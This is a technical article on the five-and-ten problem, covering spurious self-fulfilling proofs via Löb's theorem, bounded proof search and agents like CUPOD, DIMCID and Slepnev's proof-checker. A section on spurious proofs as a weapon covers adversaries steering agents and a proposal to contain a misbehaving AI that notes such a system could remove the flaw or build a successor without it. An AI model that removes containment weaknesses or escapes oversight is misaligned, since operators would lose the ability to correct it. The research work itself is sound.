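Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in setting up the example. The code treats the bills differently, since the $5 is what the agent takes on finding a proof and the $10 is what it takes otherwise. To see how much depends on this, exchange the two roles and leave the universe as it was:

```
A():
    search for proofs of the same nine sentences
    if the search finds a proof with y > x:  return 10
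    otherwise:                               return 5
```

This agent looks worse designed, since it will settle for the $5 unless it can prove that the $10 is better. But it takes the $10, and showing this doesn't require Löb's theorem:

1. S proves A = 5 → U = 5, from the universe's code.
2. S proves A = 10 → U = 10, from the universe's code.
3. Together these are the sentence for x = 5 and y = 10.
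4. Since 10 > 5, the agent returns 10.

This proof is natural because it follows what the universe program does with each action. The same proof is available to the original agent, but the agent has no instruction to act on it.

However, the mirror-image agent can also find spurious proofs. The sentence for (0, 10) is "if A = 5 then U = 0, and if A = 10 then U = 10". A proof of this sentence would make the agent return 10, and if the agent returns 10, the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, S proves it. This proof that the $5 is worthless is just as spurious as the proof that the $10 is worthless, but it does no harm here because it leads the agent to take the better bill.

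If the payoffs are swapped, so that the universe pays 10 for returning 5 and 5 for returning 10, the fallback becomes the better action. A proof of the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 0, and if A = 10 then U = 5" makes the mirror-image agent return 10, and returning 10 makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10, just as the original agent did. Both agents take the action that requires a proof rather than the fallback, whichever pays more.

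## How long the agent must search

The derivation of the spurious proof assumed an idealised search. Suppose instead that the agent checks every text of at most k symbols and then gives up:

```
A():
    for each text of at most k symbols:
        if it is a proof of one of the nine sentences, with x > y:  return 5
    return 10
```

This program always halts. With a very small k it takes the $10, because no proof is that short. When k is above some threshold it always takes the $5, but proving this requires a bounded version of Löb's theorem.

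### Why the ordinary theorem is not enough

The derivation began with □P → A = 5. With the new code, we can derive only □ₖP → A = 5, because a proof longer than k symbols has no effect on the agent. The rest of the argument then gives □ₖP → P, whereas Löb's theorem requires □P → P. Even if S proved P, the agent would take the $5 only if some proof of P had at most k symbols.

The theorem can't be repaired just by writing □ₖ for □, because a consistent S can prove □ₖP → P for a particular k without proving P. For example, let k be 1,000 and let P be the sentence 0 = 1. If S is consistent, no text of up to 1,000 symbols proves 0 = 1. There are only finitely many such texts, so S can check them all and prove that none is a proof of 0 = 1. S therefore proves that □ₖP is false, which makes □ₖP → P vacuously provable, but S doesn't prove 0 = 1 because it is consistent.

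The same check works for any other limit. But S can't prove the statement for all limits at once, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A bounded theorem therefore has to start from a single proof that holds for every k.

### Critch's bounded theorem

Critch considers a family of sentences p(k), one for each number k, and a function f that sets the length limit f(k) for each of them. His theorem is:

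> Suppose S proves: for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).
> Then there is a threshold K such that S proves: for every k > K, p(k).

The theorem has two sets of conditions. The first is that S must be able to represent computable functions, introduce abbreviations, and write the number k in roughly lg k symbols, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. Binary notation meets the last requirement. For example, it writes a million in 20 digits. Proof length is measured in symbols rather than lines, because a three-line proof could have a line too long for any computer to store.

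The other condition is that f must grow fast enough. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that such a proof exists, and Critch writes E(n) for a bound on the length of that second proof. The limit f(k) must eventually outgrow E(c·lg k) for every constant c. If E(n) is a constant multiple of n, then f(k) = k grows much faster than necessary.

For the two bills, let P(k) be the sentence P about the agent with limit k: "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". S proves each of these lines:

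1. **For every k, □ₖP(k) → A = 5.** This comes from the agent's code.
2. **For every k, A = 5 → P(k).** This comes from the universe's code and logic, as before.
3. **For every k, □ₖP(k) → P(k).** This chains the two lines above.
4. **For every k > K, P(k).** This is the bounded theorem with f(k) = k.
5. **For every k > K, A = 5.** As before, P(k) is true only if the agent returns 5.

One proof of line 3 covers every agent because their programs differ only in the number k. If S is sound, every agent with a limit above K takes the $5. An agent returns 5 only after finding a proof of a sentence with x > y, and P(k) is the only such sentence that a sound S could prove. So P(k) must have a proof of at most k symbols.

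Critch's length estimates show why the proof fits within the agent's search limit. If a general statement about all k has a proof of N symbols, then the statement for one particular k has a proof of at most 2N + C + lg k symbols, where C is a constant. Doubling k doubles the allowed proof length but adds only one symbol to this estimate.

The theorem's proof follows the ordinary one but limits the lengths of the proofs it uses. Critch picks an intermediate limit g(k), which outgrows lg k but is small enough for f(k) to outgrow E(g(k)). He then constructs a sentence B(k) that S proves equivalent to "if B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Suppose B(k) has such a proof. S can verify this in E(g(k)) symbols, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k) that, for large k, is shorter than f(k). By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) follows. This argument proves the conditional,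 and therefore B(k), for all large k. Because it is a single proof of fixed length, the proofs of its instances grow only like lg k and are eventually shorter than g(k). So B(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, restate the theorem on the assumption that E is linear. (They ask only that f exceed some multiple of lg k, while the original proof needs it to outgrow every multiple. The choice f(k) = k meets both conditions.)

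### An example with invented lengths

Nobody has measured the proofs for the two bills, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the natural proof of both payoffs takes 300 symbols, and the shortest spurious proof takes 10,000 for any agent whose limit is high enough. (The second figure would really vary by a few symbols with k.)

| Limit k | What the search can reach | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
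| 100 | neither proof | takes the $10 | 10 |
| 5,000 | the natural proof | takes the $10 | 10 |
| 20,000 | the natural proof and the spurious one | takes the $5 | 5 |

The agent with a limit of 20,000 can check everything that the agent with a limit of 5,000 checks, but it ends up with $5 less.

If S is sound, it has no spurious proof about the 5,000-symbol agent at any length, because that agent takes the $10 and gets 10, which makes P(5,000) false. Replacing 20,000 with 5,000 throughout the other agent's spurious proof would not produce a valid proof, because one of the steps requires a higher limit. Raising the limit changes the program, and P becomes true and provable of the changed program.

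With these figures, a limit between 300 and 10,000 symbols would work well. Suppose the universe instead gave 10 for returning 5 and 5 for returning 10. The 5,000-symbol agent would find the natural proof that returning 5 yields more, and would get 10. The 100-symbol agent would miss that proof and stay with its fallback. But to choose a limit in this range, the designer would have to know the length of the shortest spurious proof.

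Critch and colleagues give examples from the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a longer search helps and others in which it hurts. Their program CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof, in at most k characters, that its opponent will defect. Against an opponent that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates and loses, because no proof fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. But when CUPOD(k) plays a copy of itself, the bounded theorem implies that both copies defect if k is large. With a limit of ten characters, both would cooperate and do better. Like the agent with the two bills, CUPOD has the better action as its fallback but abandons it because of a self-fulfilling proof.

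### A bounded agent that misled its designers

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID ("Defect if My Cooperation Implies Defection"), a program that searches for a proof of a conditional about its own action. The proof must have at most k characters and show that if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects. DIMCID defects if it finds such a proof and cooperates otherwise. In an exercise marked "easy", they ask what happens when DIMCID plays a program that always cooperates. Their answer is that both cooperate.

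*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that this answer is wrong for large k. Adding a few symbols to a proof that DIMCID defects gives a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, then its opponent defects", which is vacuously true, like "if A = 10 then U = 0". Finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent, even one that always cooperates, once k is large enough.

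The theorem allows a limit f(k) smaller than k because of the few extra symbols. In similar proofs, Critch and colleagues set f(k) to half of k, rounded down. A proof that fills half the agent's limit then leaves room to convert it into a proof of the sentence the agent is looking for.

DIMCID's mistake doesn't hurt it against an unconditional cooperator, since defecting has the higher payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma anyway. In the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning costs the agent $5.

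### The cost of checking a proof inside the system

Critch argued that it seemed reasonable to expect E to be linear for practical theorem provers, though he did not prove it. His reason was that encoding a proof and checking its lines both take space or time proportional to the proof's length. In the 2022 restatement, linearity is an assumption.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* replaces that assumption with a theorem for one concrete system, Peano arithmetic with two extra constants that stand for cooperating and defecting. If a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is bounded by a polynomial in n of degree 16. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the result. The proof of this theorem takes up about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. Language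 models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every theorem.

A polynomial bound of degree 16 is much weaker than a linear one, because doubling n multiplies n¹⁶ by 65,536. It is still good enough, because the argument only involves checking proofs whose length grows like a power of lg k, and k eventually outgrows every power of lg k.

The paper's bounded theorem applies to any formula of the system with one free variable, including P(k), though the paper doesn't discuss the two bills. So for an agent that searches in this system, showing that a threshold exists no longer requires an unproved assumption about efficiency.

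The new bound is little help in locating the threshold. As a rough illustration, if every constant in Critch's growth condition is set to 1, a linear bound requires lg k to be less than k, which is true for every k. The n¹⁶ bound requires (lg k)¹⁶ to be less than k, which stays true only once k passes about 2¹⁰⁸, a 33-digit number. This figure reflects what the polynomial bound can guarantee. Checking may actually take far less work, and the agent may find a spurious proof at a much smaller k.

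### Does a finite search escape the theorem?

Some readers object that Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that stops searching after, say, a million characters. The theorem concerns formal systems closed under deduction, so if they prove P and "if P then Q", they also prove Q, however long the proof. The sentences the agent can prove within its limit are not closed in this way. If the proofs of P and of "if P then Q" each take 900,000 characters, combining them exceeds the limit, and the agent may never find a proof of Q.

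The objection is right about the sentences whose proofs the agent can find, and it is a good reason not to apply the ordinary theorem to them. But only the agent's search is limited. S has proofs of every length, and it can express and prove facts about a search that stops at k. The bounded theorem uses S to reason about the limited search, then shows that the resulting proof is short enough for that search to find.

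The sentence B(k) refers to its own provability in a finite number of symbols, so it avoids an infinite regress in which the agent proves that it proves that it proves, and so on. The proof seems to need such a regress, which is another reason people might expect a finite search to fail. Critch and colleagues report that this is the most common reason people wrongly expect a program like FairBot to defect against its copy.

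This answers the objection for every limit above K, but not for the limit of a million characters. To show that an agent with that limit takes the $5, one would need to calculate K or write out a spurious proof that fits.

### What remains unknown about k

The published theorems prove that a threshold exists but don't calculate it. Critch and colleagues ask what CUPOD does against its copy when k is 10¹², but their theorem covers only "k large", and they don't show that 10¹² is large enough. Their open problems include developing a version of the theorem that tracks proof lengths and a program that reports the length each search needs.

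Even less is known about searches that fail. An agent whose list contains only the figures 5 and 10 has no spurious proof to find, so if S is consistent, it takes the $10 at every k. For any fixed k, S can prove this by checking every text up to the limit. But with a few more symbols, such a proof also shows that S has no contradiction of nearly k symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* cites a result by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that a proof that S has no contradiction of up to n symbols must have at least nᵋ symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. Whether a proof of about n symbols exists is an open question. So another program with the same limit k might be unable to prove that this agent takes the $10.

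A limit on proof length also doesn't keep the search time practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of texts 10,000 symbols long has about 17,000 digits, so an agent whose code allowed proofs of that length would never finish checking them one by one on any computer. Critch and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and that a search guided by heuristics could be much faster. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two such programs until they cooperate, but leave building them as an open problem.

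## Which proof is found first, and who supplies it

The agent with fallback 10 takes no notice of a proof that the $10 is better. A designer might remove this bias by letting a proof in either direction settle the choice:

```
A():
    for each text, shortest first:
        if it is a proof of one of the nine sentences:
            if x > y:  return 5
            if y > x:  return 10
```

This agent acts on the first proof it finds that ranks the two bills. In the simple universe it takes the $10, because the sentence for x = 5 and y = 10 has a short natural proof in which each payoff comes from one line of the universe program. To be found first, a proof that the $10 is worth nothing would have to describe the agent's own search, build a self-referential sentence and go through the steps of Löb's theorem, all in fewer symbols than the natural proof. Nobody has written out both proofs in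 full, so this comparison is informal. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* also predicts that an agent of this kind will find the correct proof first in simple cases.

This agent returns 10 and gets 10, so the sentence P ("if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0") is false, and a sound S doesn't prove it at any length. So no spurious proof lies further down the list for the agent to miss by stopping early. Changing the search's order or raising its limit changes the program that the proofs are about.

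### The objection about order

The objection that failed for the agent with fallback 10 is valid here. The first line of the derivation, □P → A = 5, no longer follows from the code, because the agent might find a proof favouring the $10 and stop searching before it reaches any proof of P.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, which raised the objection, considers closing the gap by having the agent prove that a sentence with a proof never has a shorter disproof. But S can't prove this if it is consistent. The sentence 0 = 1 has a short disproof, so proving the general claim would let S prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, and therefore that S is consistent.

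Benson-Tilsen made a similar point in 2014 about an agent that looks for one utility value for each bill. Two steps in the derivation that the agent takes the $5 go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds that proof", and Benson-Tilsen marks both with an asterisk. To justify them, S must be able to prove that any proof of "if A = 10 then U = 0" comes before every proof that gives the $10 a different utility. S can't always justify these steps, because the same argument with the bills exchanged would then prove that the agent takes the $10, and S would be inconsistent.

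In a comment under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, Vladimir Nesov described the five-and-ten problem as a test for decision algorithms and wrote that the breakdown is "not at all inevitable". He added that one often has to change an algorithm before running the test on it.

### "Proved before any rival"

The first line of the derivation can be saved by making it weaker. Let F(P) mean "some text proves P, and no earlier text proves a sentence that ranks the $10 higher". S then proves:

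1. **F(P) → A = 5.** This comes from the new agent's code.
2. **A = 5 → P.** This comes from the universe's code and logic, as before.
3. **F(P) → P.** This chains the two lines above.

Getting from line 3 to P would require a version of Löb's theorem with F in place of □, and that version is false in the simple universe. Suppose that the natural proof takes 300 symbols and that no earlier text proves P. Checking a finite number of texts confirms this, so S proves that F(P) is false. Line 3 is then vacuously true, and S proves it. But P is false, because the agent takes the $10.

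Löb's proof uses three facts about provability, and the first fails for F because S can prove a sentence without proving that F holds for it. In this universe, F holds only for sentences with a proof that comes before the natural proof that the $10 is better, so F amounts to a length limit. For example, F doesn't hold for a theorem whose shortest proof has 500 symbols, because the natural proof comes earlier.

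Logicians have long studied a close relative of F. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's incompleteness theorem by using a modified notion of provability. A sentence is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation comes at least as early. Results about this notion show how much can go wrong when "provable" is replaced with "proved first". They don't automatically apply to the two bills, because there the competing sentence isn't the negation but a different sentence that may well be a theorem.

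*An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) points out that if S is consistent, exactly the same sentences are Rosser-provable and provable. A theorem's negation then has no proof that could come before the theorem's own. But S can't prove in general that the two notions agree, and Löb's theorem depends on what S can prove about provability.

The first of the three facts holds for Rosser's notion. Kurahashi (2019) shows in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* that no version of Rosser provability satisfies both the second, which lets S combine proofs, and the third, □P → □□P. The reason is much the same as for F. S proves, by checking finitely many texts, that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable, so a version of Löb's theorem for Rosser provability would make 0 = 1 a theorem.

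*Visibility Theory* (2026) reports that for a long time logicians didn't know which of the two properties fails. The answer depends on how one lists the proofs. Kurahashi cites constructions in which only the third property fails, only the second fails, or both fail. To see why the second might fail, suppose that proofs of P and "if P then Q" both come before any proofs of their negations. The proof of Q that combines them is longer than either, and S may be unable to rule out a proof of not-Q in between.

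The order of proofs also matters for Rosser's version of Henkin's question, which concerns a sentence that S proves equivalent to its own Rosser provability. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020), citing earlier work by Kurahashi, explains that some standard ways of listing proofs allow such a sentence to be independent, while others don't. Suppose an agent took the $5 if a proof of "A = 5" came before any proof of its negation, and otherwise took the $10. Then "A = 5" would be such a sentence, and Löb's theorem alone would not settle which bill the agent takes.

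### When the agent knows its search order

Benson-Tilsen works out what happens when S can prove what the order is. This agent considers the bills one at a time. For each bill, it goes down a list of possible figures and checks whether S proves "if I take this bill, I get this figure". It checks using an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given sentence has a proof. The agent records the first figure for which S proves the sentence, and then takes the bill with the higher recorded figure. If the figures are equal, it takes the $10.

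Benson-Tilsen proves that the choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first figure on each list. With the two bills, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first figure on the list for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first figure on the list for the $5.

For example, suppose the list for the $5 starts with 5 and the list for the $10 starts with 0:

1. Suppose S proves that A is not 10.
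2. Then S also proves "if A = 10 then U = 0", vacuously. The agent asks about 0 first, so it records 0 for the $10.
3. S proves "if A = 5 then U = 5" from the universe's code, so the agent records 5 for the $5.
4. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5, and A is not 10.

S can formalize these steps, so it proves that if "A is not 10" is provable, then A is not 10. By Löb's theorem, S proves that A is not 10. If the list for the $10 starts with 10 instead, the second step fails, because the agent records 10 for the $10 whether or not S proves that A is not 10. The agent then takes the $10.

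If both lists start with 0, the rule for ties determines whether the agent takes the $5 or the $10. A programmer could easily set that rule either way without giving it any thought.

With the oracle, it no longer matters which proof comes first. The oracle answers yes whenever a sentence has a proof, however long the proof is and whatever else is provable. The order of the questions still matters, and it is written in the agent's code, so proofs in S can use it.

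### Slepnev's three programs

Another way to remove the competition between proofs is to let a different program choose the proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, March 2012) describes an agent that receives a text and checks whether it is a valid proof that some action is best. If it is, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it decides by its own methods. The design looks cautious because a program can check proofs reliably and the agent acts on a supplied proof only after checking it.

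Slepnev first tried giving the agent a fixed text that proved something about the agent's response to that same text. This can't work, because the proof would have to contain a statement that contains the whole proof. He therefore added a program Q that generates the text. A statement about the agent's response to Q's output needs to include only the source code of Q, which can be short. Lightly reformatted, with Q written out from Slepnev's description, the programs are:

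```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5
    otherwise:      return 10

A(text):
    if text is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
        "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":  return a
    otherwise:  decide by any other method

Q():
    for each possible text:
        if it is a proof of X:  return it
```

In this version A takes an input, and its action is A(Q()). Action 1 corresponds to taking the $5, and any other action to taking the $10. The sentence that the agent looks for has two halves. The first gives the payoff u of action a, and the second states that no other action pays more. X is the sentence of this form for a = 1 and u = 5:

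> X: (A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5) and (A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5)

X mentions Q, and Q's code mentions X. Quining makes this possible. S proves each of these lines:

1. **□X → Q returns a proof of X.** Q checks every text until it finds one.
2. **If Q returns a proof of X, then A(Q()) = 1.** The agent checks the text, finds that it is valid, and returns the action that X recommends.
3. **A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5.** This comes from the universe's code.
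4. **A(Q()) = 1 → X.** The first half of X is line 3, and the second half is vacuously true.
5. **□X → X.** This chains lines 1, 2 and 4.
6. **X.** This follows by Löb's theorem.
7. **A(Q()) = 1 and U() = 5.** Since S proves X, it proves □X, and lines 1 to 3 do the rest.

So Q finds a proof of X, the agent confirms that the proof is valid, and the universe returns 5, although it returns 10 for any other action.

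The agent never uses its other method, even if that method is flawless. It would do so only if Q returned a text that failed the check, but Q returns only proofs of X. If X had no proof, Q would search forever and return nothing for the agent to reject. By Löb's theorem, X does have a proof, so Q returns one and it passes the check.

The objection about order doesn't affect line 1, because Q searches for a proof of one sentence and passes over everything else, including natural proofs that action 2 yields 10 and no other action yields more. In the discussion under *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Nesov said Q is dangerous because it accepts only the spurious argument and the agent acts on what Q finds. He compared Q's selectivity to motivated scepticism. An ordinary proof search would stop at the natural proof. Slepnev used FairBot, the program that cooperates with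 its own copy, to draw the same contrast. FairBot also looks for a proof of a single statement and never stops early because it has proved something else.

The derivation would still work if action 1 were much worse than the others. Suppose the universe also offers an action 3, which loses $1,000. Someone could replace X with the sentence "action 3 yields −1,000, and every other action yields at most −1,000". If a proof of this sentence made the agent choose action 3, the first half would be true and the second half vacuously true, so the same seven lines apply. Slepnev concluded that valid arguments can lead such an agent to choose arbitrary actions, and that it isn't enough for a proof searcher to return only valid proofs. Nesov connected this with "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and wrote that such a system "can argue you into doing anything at all".

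Like any search through all texts, Q would be far too slow in practice. Slepnev asked whether a program could construct the self-referential proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem. He had first tried to build Q this way and failed, though he thought it might still be possible. In reply, a forum user called gRR sketched a program that joins two shorter proofs and adds X as the last line, but did not write out either proof.

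### Spurious proofs as a weapon

Anyone who can choose the text that Slepnev's agent reads can control what it does. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, treats this as a weakness that even a highly intelligent system might have. Casper defines an "Achilles Heel" as a lasting flaw in a system's decision-making that a designer can introduce. It causes bad choices in unusual situations but hardly affects performance in ordinary ones.

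One agent in Casper's survey obeys any proof that it will take a certain action, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that it takes the $5. Casper writes that it doesn't matter whether an adversary presents the proof or the agent thinks of it.

This sketch, applied to both bills, would show that the agent takes the $5 and also that it takes the $10. Casper answers in a footnote that if the agent can prove the two actions are mutually exclusive, it will obey only the first proof it receives, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails for a second. It then matters who finds the proof. An adversary who supplies the proof, as Q does, also decides which one comes first. When the agent searches for proofs itself, the sketch doesn't determine which one it finds first.

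Casper suggests that this weakness could be useful for containment. If a powerful system began to misbehave, its operators could present it with a proof that it will take some harmless action. Casper thinks the most promising way to introduce the weakness is to teach the system to respect such proofs, but concedes that a system that knew about the weakness could correct it or build a successor without it. Casper does not build or test such a system.

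Casper also expects the flaw to be subtle, arguing that it does damage only when the system happens to find a spurious proof or meets an adversary who can read its source code. If so, how subtle the flaw is depends on how often an agent would find such a proof by accident.

### A payoff that takes long to compute

Slepnev found it troubling that someone might build a badly behaved proof searcher without meaning to. His example changes only the universe. For the two bills it becomes:

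```
U():
    if A() = 5:  return 5
    run a long and complicated computation
    return 10
```

The $10 is still worth 10, but proving this now takes more work, because the proof has to show that the computation finishes. If S has no shortcut, the proof must follow the computation step by step. (Some long computations do have shortcuts, such as counting to a billion, where induction gives a short proof in S that the program finishes.) The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it doesn't use the payoff for the $10.

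Take the invented lengths used earlier, 300 symbols for the natural proof in the simple universe and 10,000 for a spurious one. Suppose also that the computation takes 10,000 steps and that the natural proof needs 100 symbols for each step. This adds a million symbols to the natural proof. If an agent acts on the shortest proof that ranks the two bills, and the spurious proof exists, the results are:

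| Universe | Natural proof | Spurious proof | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple, $10 pays 10 | 300 symbols | none | takes the $10 | 10 |
| hard branch pays 10 | 1,000,300 symbols | 10,000 symbols | takes the $5 | 5 |
| hard branch pays 0 | 1,000,300 symbols | 10,000 symbols | takes the $5 | 5 |

In the second universe, the agent acts on the spurious proof about 990,000 symbols before it would have reached the natural one. With a search limit of 20,000 symbols, it could not have reached the natural one.

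Slepnev called the case in the third row "a further plot twist". If the hard branch pays 0, taking the $5 is correct. P is now true whatever the agent does, and a natural proof of P exists, but the agent finds the shorter proof first. That proof still relies on the agent's own choice and doesn't use the payoff of the hard branch. Its text could be the same as in the second universe, apart from the digits that describe this payoff. Slepnev still calls it spurious, although its conclusion no longer depends on the agent's leaving the $10 alone. Someone who tested the agent only in the third universe would see it make the right choice and could easily conclude that it had worked out the payoffs.

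### What is proved about the accidental case

Slepnev described the accidental case in a single paragraph, without a proof. Whether Löb's theorem supports it depends on how the agent orders its search. The design decision that he warned about was to look first at the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs. An agent that takes this literally finishes with one bill before it starts on the other:

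```
A():
    put the bill whose payoff looks easier to prove first
    for each bill a, in that order:
        for each text of at most k symbols:
            if it is a proof, for some u, of
                "A = a → U = u, and A ≠ a → U ≤ u":  return a
    return 10
```

With the hard branch in place, this agent considers the $5 first and doesn't look at the $10 until it has checked every text of up to k symbols. Let X(k) be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A is not 5 then U is at most 5". S proves for every k that A = 5 if X(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, and that X(k) holds if A = 5. By Critch's bounded theorem, if S is sound, every agent of this kind takes the $5 once k is above some threshold.

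So for this order of search, the accidental failure follows from the published theorem. The derivation doesn't depend on the length of the natural proof, and the agent would take the $5 even in the simple universe if it started with the $5 there. The hard computation contributes to the failure earlier, by making the $5 seem easier to start with.

Nobody has shown that the spurious proof in the table exists for an agent that checks all texts in order of length and acts on the first ranking it finds. The obvious approach is to apply the bounded theorem to a whole series of universes with harder and harder computations. S would have to prove that in each universe no proof favouring the $10 is shorter than some limit, and that this limit grows without bound along the series. But if S were inconsistent, it would have short proofs of everything, including that the $10 is better, and these would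 be shorter than the limit in some universe. So if S proved the general statement, it would in effect prove its own consistency.

In a single universe, S can avoid this problem by checking every text up to the limit. A written record of that check would be far longer than 10,000 symbols, so it couldn't be part of a spurious proof that short. This doesn't rule out a short spurious proof of some other kind. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* remarks that spurious proofs are more likely to come first as the universe gets more complicated, which is reasonable but informal.

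In the discussion under *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the forum user orthonormal asked about an agent that lists proofs by length and acts on the first one that identifies a best action. Could someone write a universe that guarantees a particular spurious proof comes first? Slepnev answered that he didn't know.

Several attempts by gRR show why this is difficult. In the first, the universe itself searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and everything else yields at most 5. Slepnev replied that Löb's theorem doesn't obviously apply, "because A could find a different proof earlier". gRR then argued that the universe would be unsound if A did. Slepnev pointed out that the agent can't assume soundness, since soundness implies consistency.

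A later version avoids the problem by having the universe search for a proof of the spurious sentence before doing anything else. If it finds one, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for every other action, which makes the sentence true. Löb's theorem now applies, but gRR noticed that the argument no longer depends on the agent's code. The universe finds the proof whatever agent it contains, so it never returns 10, and action 1 is the best choice. Another attempt gave the universe a stronger proof system than the agent's. Slepnev questioned a step in that argument by describing a case in which two supposedly incompatible statements are both true.

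Searching for proofs by length is not a reliable safeguard, because misleading proofs can be shorter than natural ones. Researchers at a MIRI workshop considered a related idea, half-jokingly named the "trolljecture", of using proof lengths to decide which implications should count as counterfactuals. The forum post *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with a limited search for which the wrong implication has a short proof. The opposing implication can also be proved by running the agent, but every proof of it is much longer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture based on a measure of distance between statements, but according to a note now at the top of the post, a counterexample defeats that version too.

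## Which decision rules are exposed

A sound S can prove too low a payoff for the bill the agent rejects, but not for the bill it takes. A decision rule is therefore exposed to spurious proofs if proving a low payoff for one bill can be enough to make the agent take the other. The analysis of each rule below assumes the simple universe program and a sound S.

### Satisficers

A satisficer looks for an action that is good enough. Fallenstein's 2013 note starts from a criterion that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed that year: an agent takes an action only if it has found a proof that the action achieves some goal. If the goal is "U is at least 7", the agent is a satisficer. For the two bills:

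```
A():
    for each text of at most k symbols, shortest first:
        if it is a proof, for a = 5 or a = 10, of "A = a → U ≥ 7":  return a
    return 5
```

The criterion doesn't cover the case in which the search fails. This version then takes the $5, so its fallback gives it no help.

To choose the $5 because of a proof, the agent would need to find a proof of "if A = 5 then U ≥ 7". Fallenstein's argument rules this out:

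1. The agent acts on the proof, so A = 5.
2. S is sound, so the implication is true, and its "if" part is true as well.
3. Therefore U is at least 7.
4. But the universe program pays 5 when A = 5, which is a contradiction.

The agent proves something only about the action it takes, so it can't act on a vacuous truth. The sentence "if A = 10 then U ≥ 7" has a short natural proof, and once k is large enough to allow that proof, the agent takes the $10.

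Löb's theorem doesn't help produce a spurious proof here. Let P be "if A = 5 then U ≥ 7". In the derivation for Demski and Garrabrant's agent, a proof of P made the agent take the $5, and taking the $5 made P true. Here, taking the $5 makes P false, so P can't be derived from the statement that P is provable.

S does prove P. The agent halts and returns 10, so S can prove from a record of the run that A is not 5, and P follows vacuously. But every proof of P comes later in the search than the natural proof about the $10. If one had come earlier, the agent would have returned 5, and S would have proved a falsehood.

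The rule has a drawback if the designer sets the threshold too low. With a threshold of 4, "if A = 5 then U ≥ 4" and "if A = 10 then U ≥ 4" both have short natural proofs, and the agent acts on whichever it finds first. The order might depend on something as trivial as 5 having one digit fewer than 10. If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5 less than it could have, even though its proof is natural rather than spurious and the payoff meets the threshold.

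If the threshold is 12, the agent can't prove that either bill yields that much, so its search fails and it takes its fallback action. The designer therefore has to know roughly what payoffs are possible to set a useful threshold.

### Meliorizers

Fallenstein considers whether more realistic agents might avoid the five-and-ten problem. The problem affects maximizers because they compare the payoffs of different actions. A realistic agent usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is best. But such an agent might still be a meliorizer, which also has to compare payoffs before it leaves its fallback.

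In Fallenstein's version, a meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback takes the $5 if it finds proofs of two sentences:

- if A = 5 then U = m
- if A = 10 then U = n

where m is greater than n. If the agent acts on these proofs, soundness guarantees that m is 5. It guarantees nothing about n, because the agent has left its fallback and "A = 10" is false. Fallenstein uses n = 1, but any figure below 5 would do, including a negative one.

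Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer of this kind, with x and y in place of m and n. It looks for a proof of one sentence that joins the two implications, which is equivalent because S proves the joint sentence exactly when it proves both halves. In Slepnev's 2012 construction, a separate program supplies the proof, and Fallenstein argued that one could adapt this construction to a meliorizer. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the meliorizer's own search finds the proof without a separate program.

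The rule can leave the agent worse off than its fallback, although it seems to guarantee otherwise. The agent has to prove what the fallback pays, and if it doesn't take the fallback, every statement of the form "if the agent takes the fallback, it gets X" is vacuously true. If the designer knew that the fallback paid 10 and wrote this number into the code, the agent could look for a proof of "if A = 5 then U > 10". It would then be a satisficer with a threshold just above 10. No spurious proof could make it take the $5, because taking the $5 would make the sentence false.

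In 2010, commenters on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* considered a meliorizer for the Prisoner's Dilemma, before anyone there used that word for these agents. Their program defects unless it proves that cooperating yields X and defecting yields Y, with X greater than Y. Slepnev expected it to cooperate with a copy of itself, "for the usual Löbian reasons", but objected that it favours one action over the other and so doesn't maximize utility. Another commenter replied that the program would still defect whenever it could prove defecting was better, for example against an opponent that always cooperates, because a consistent system can't also prove that cooperating is better.

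The two bills show what is wrong with this reply. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2 and defecting against a cooperator pays 3. Let P be "if I cooperate I get 2, and if I defect I get 0":

1. If P has a proof, a long enough search finds it, and the program cooperates.
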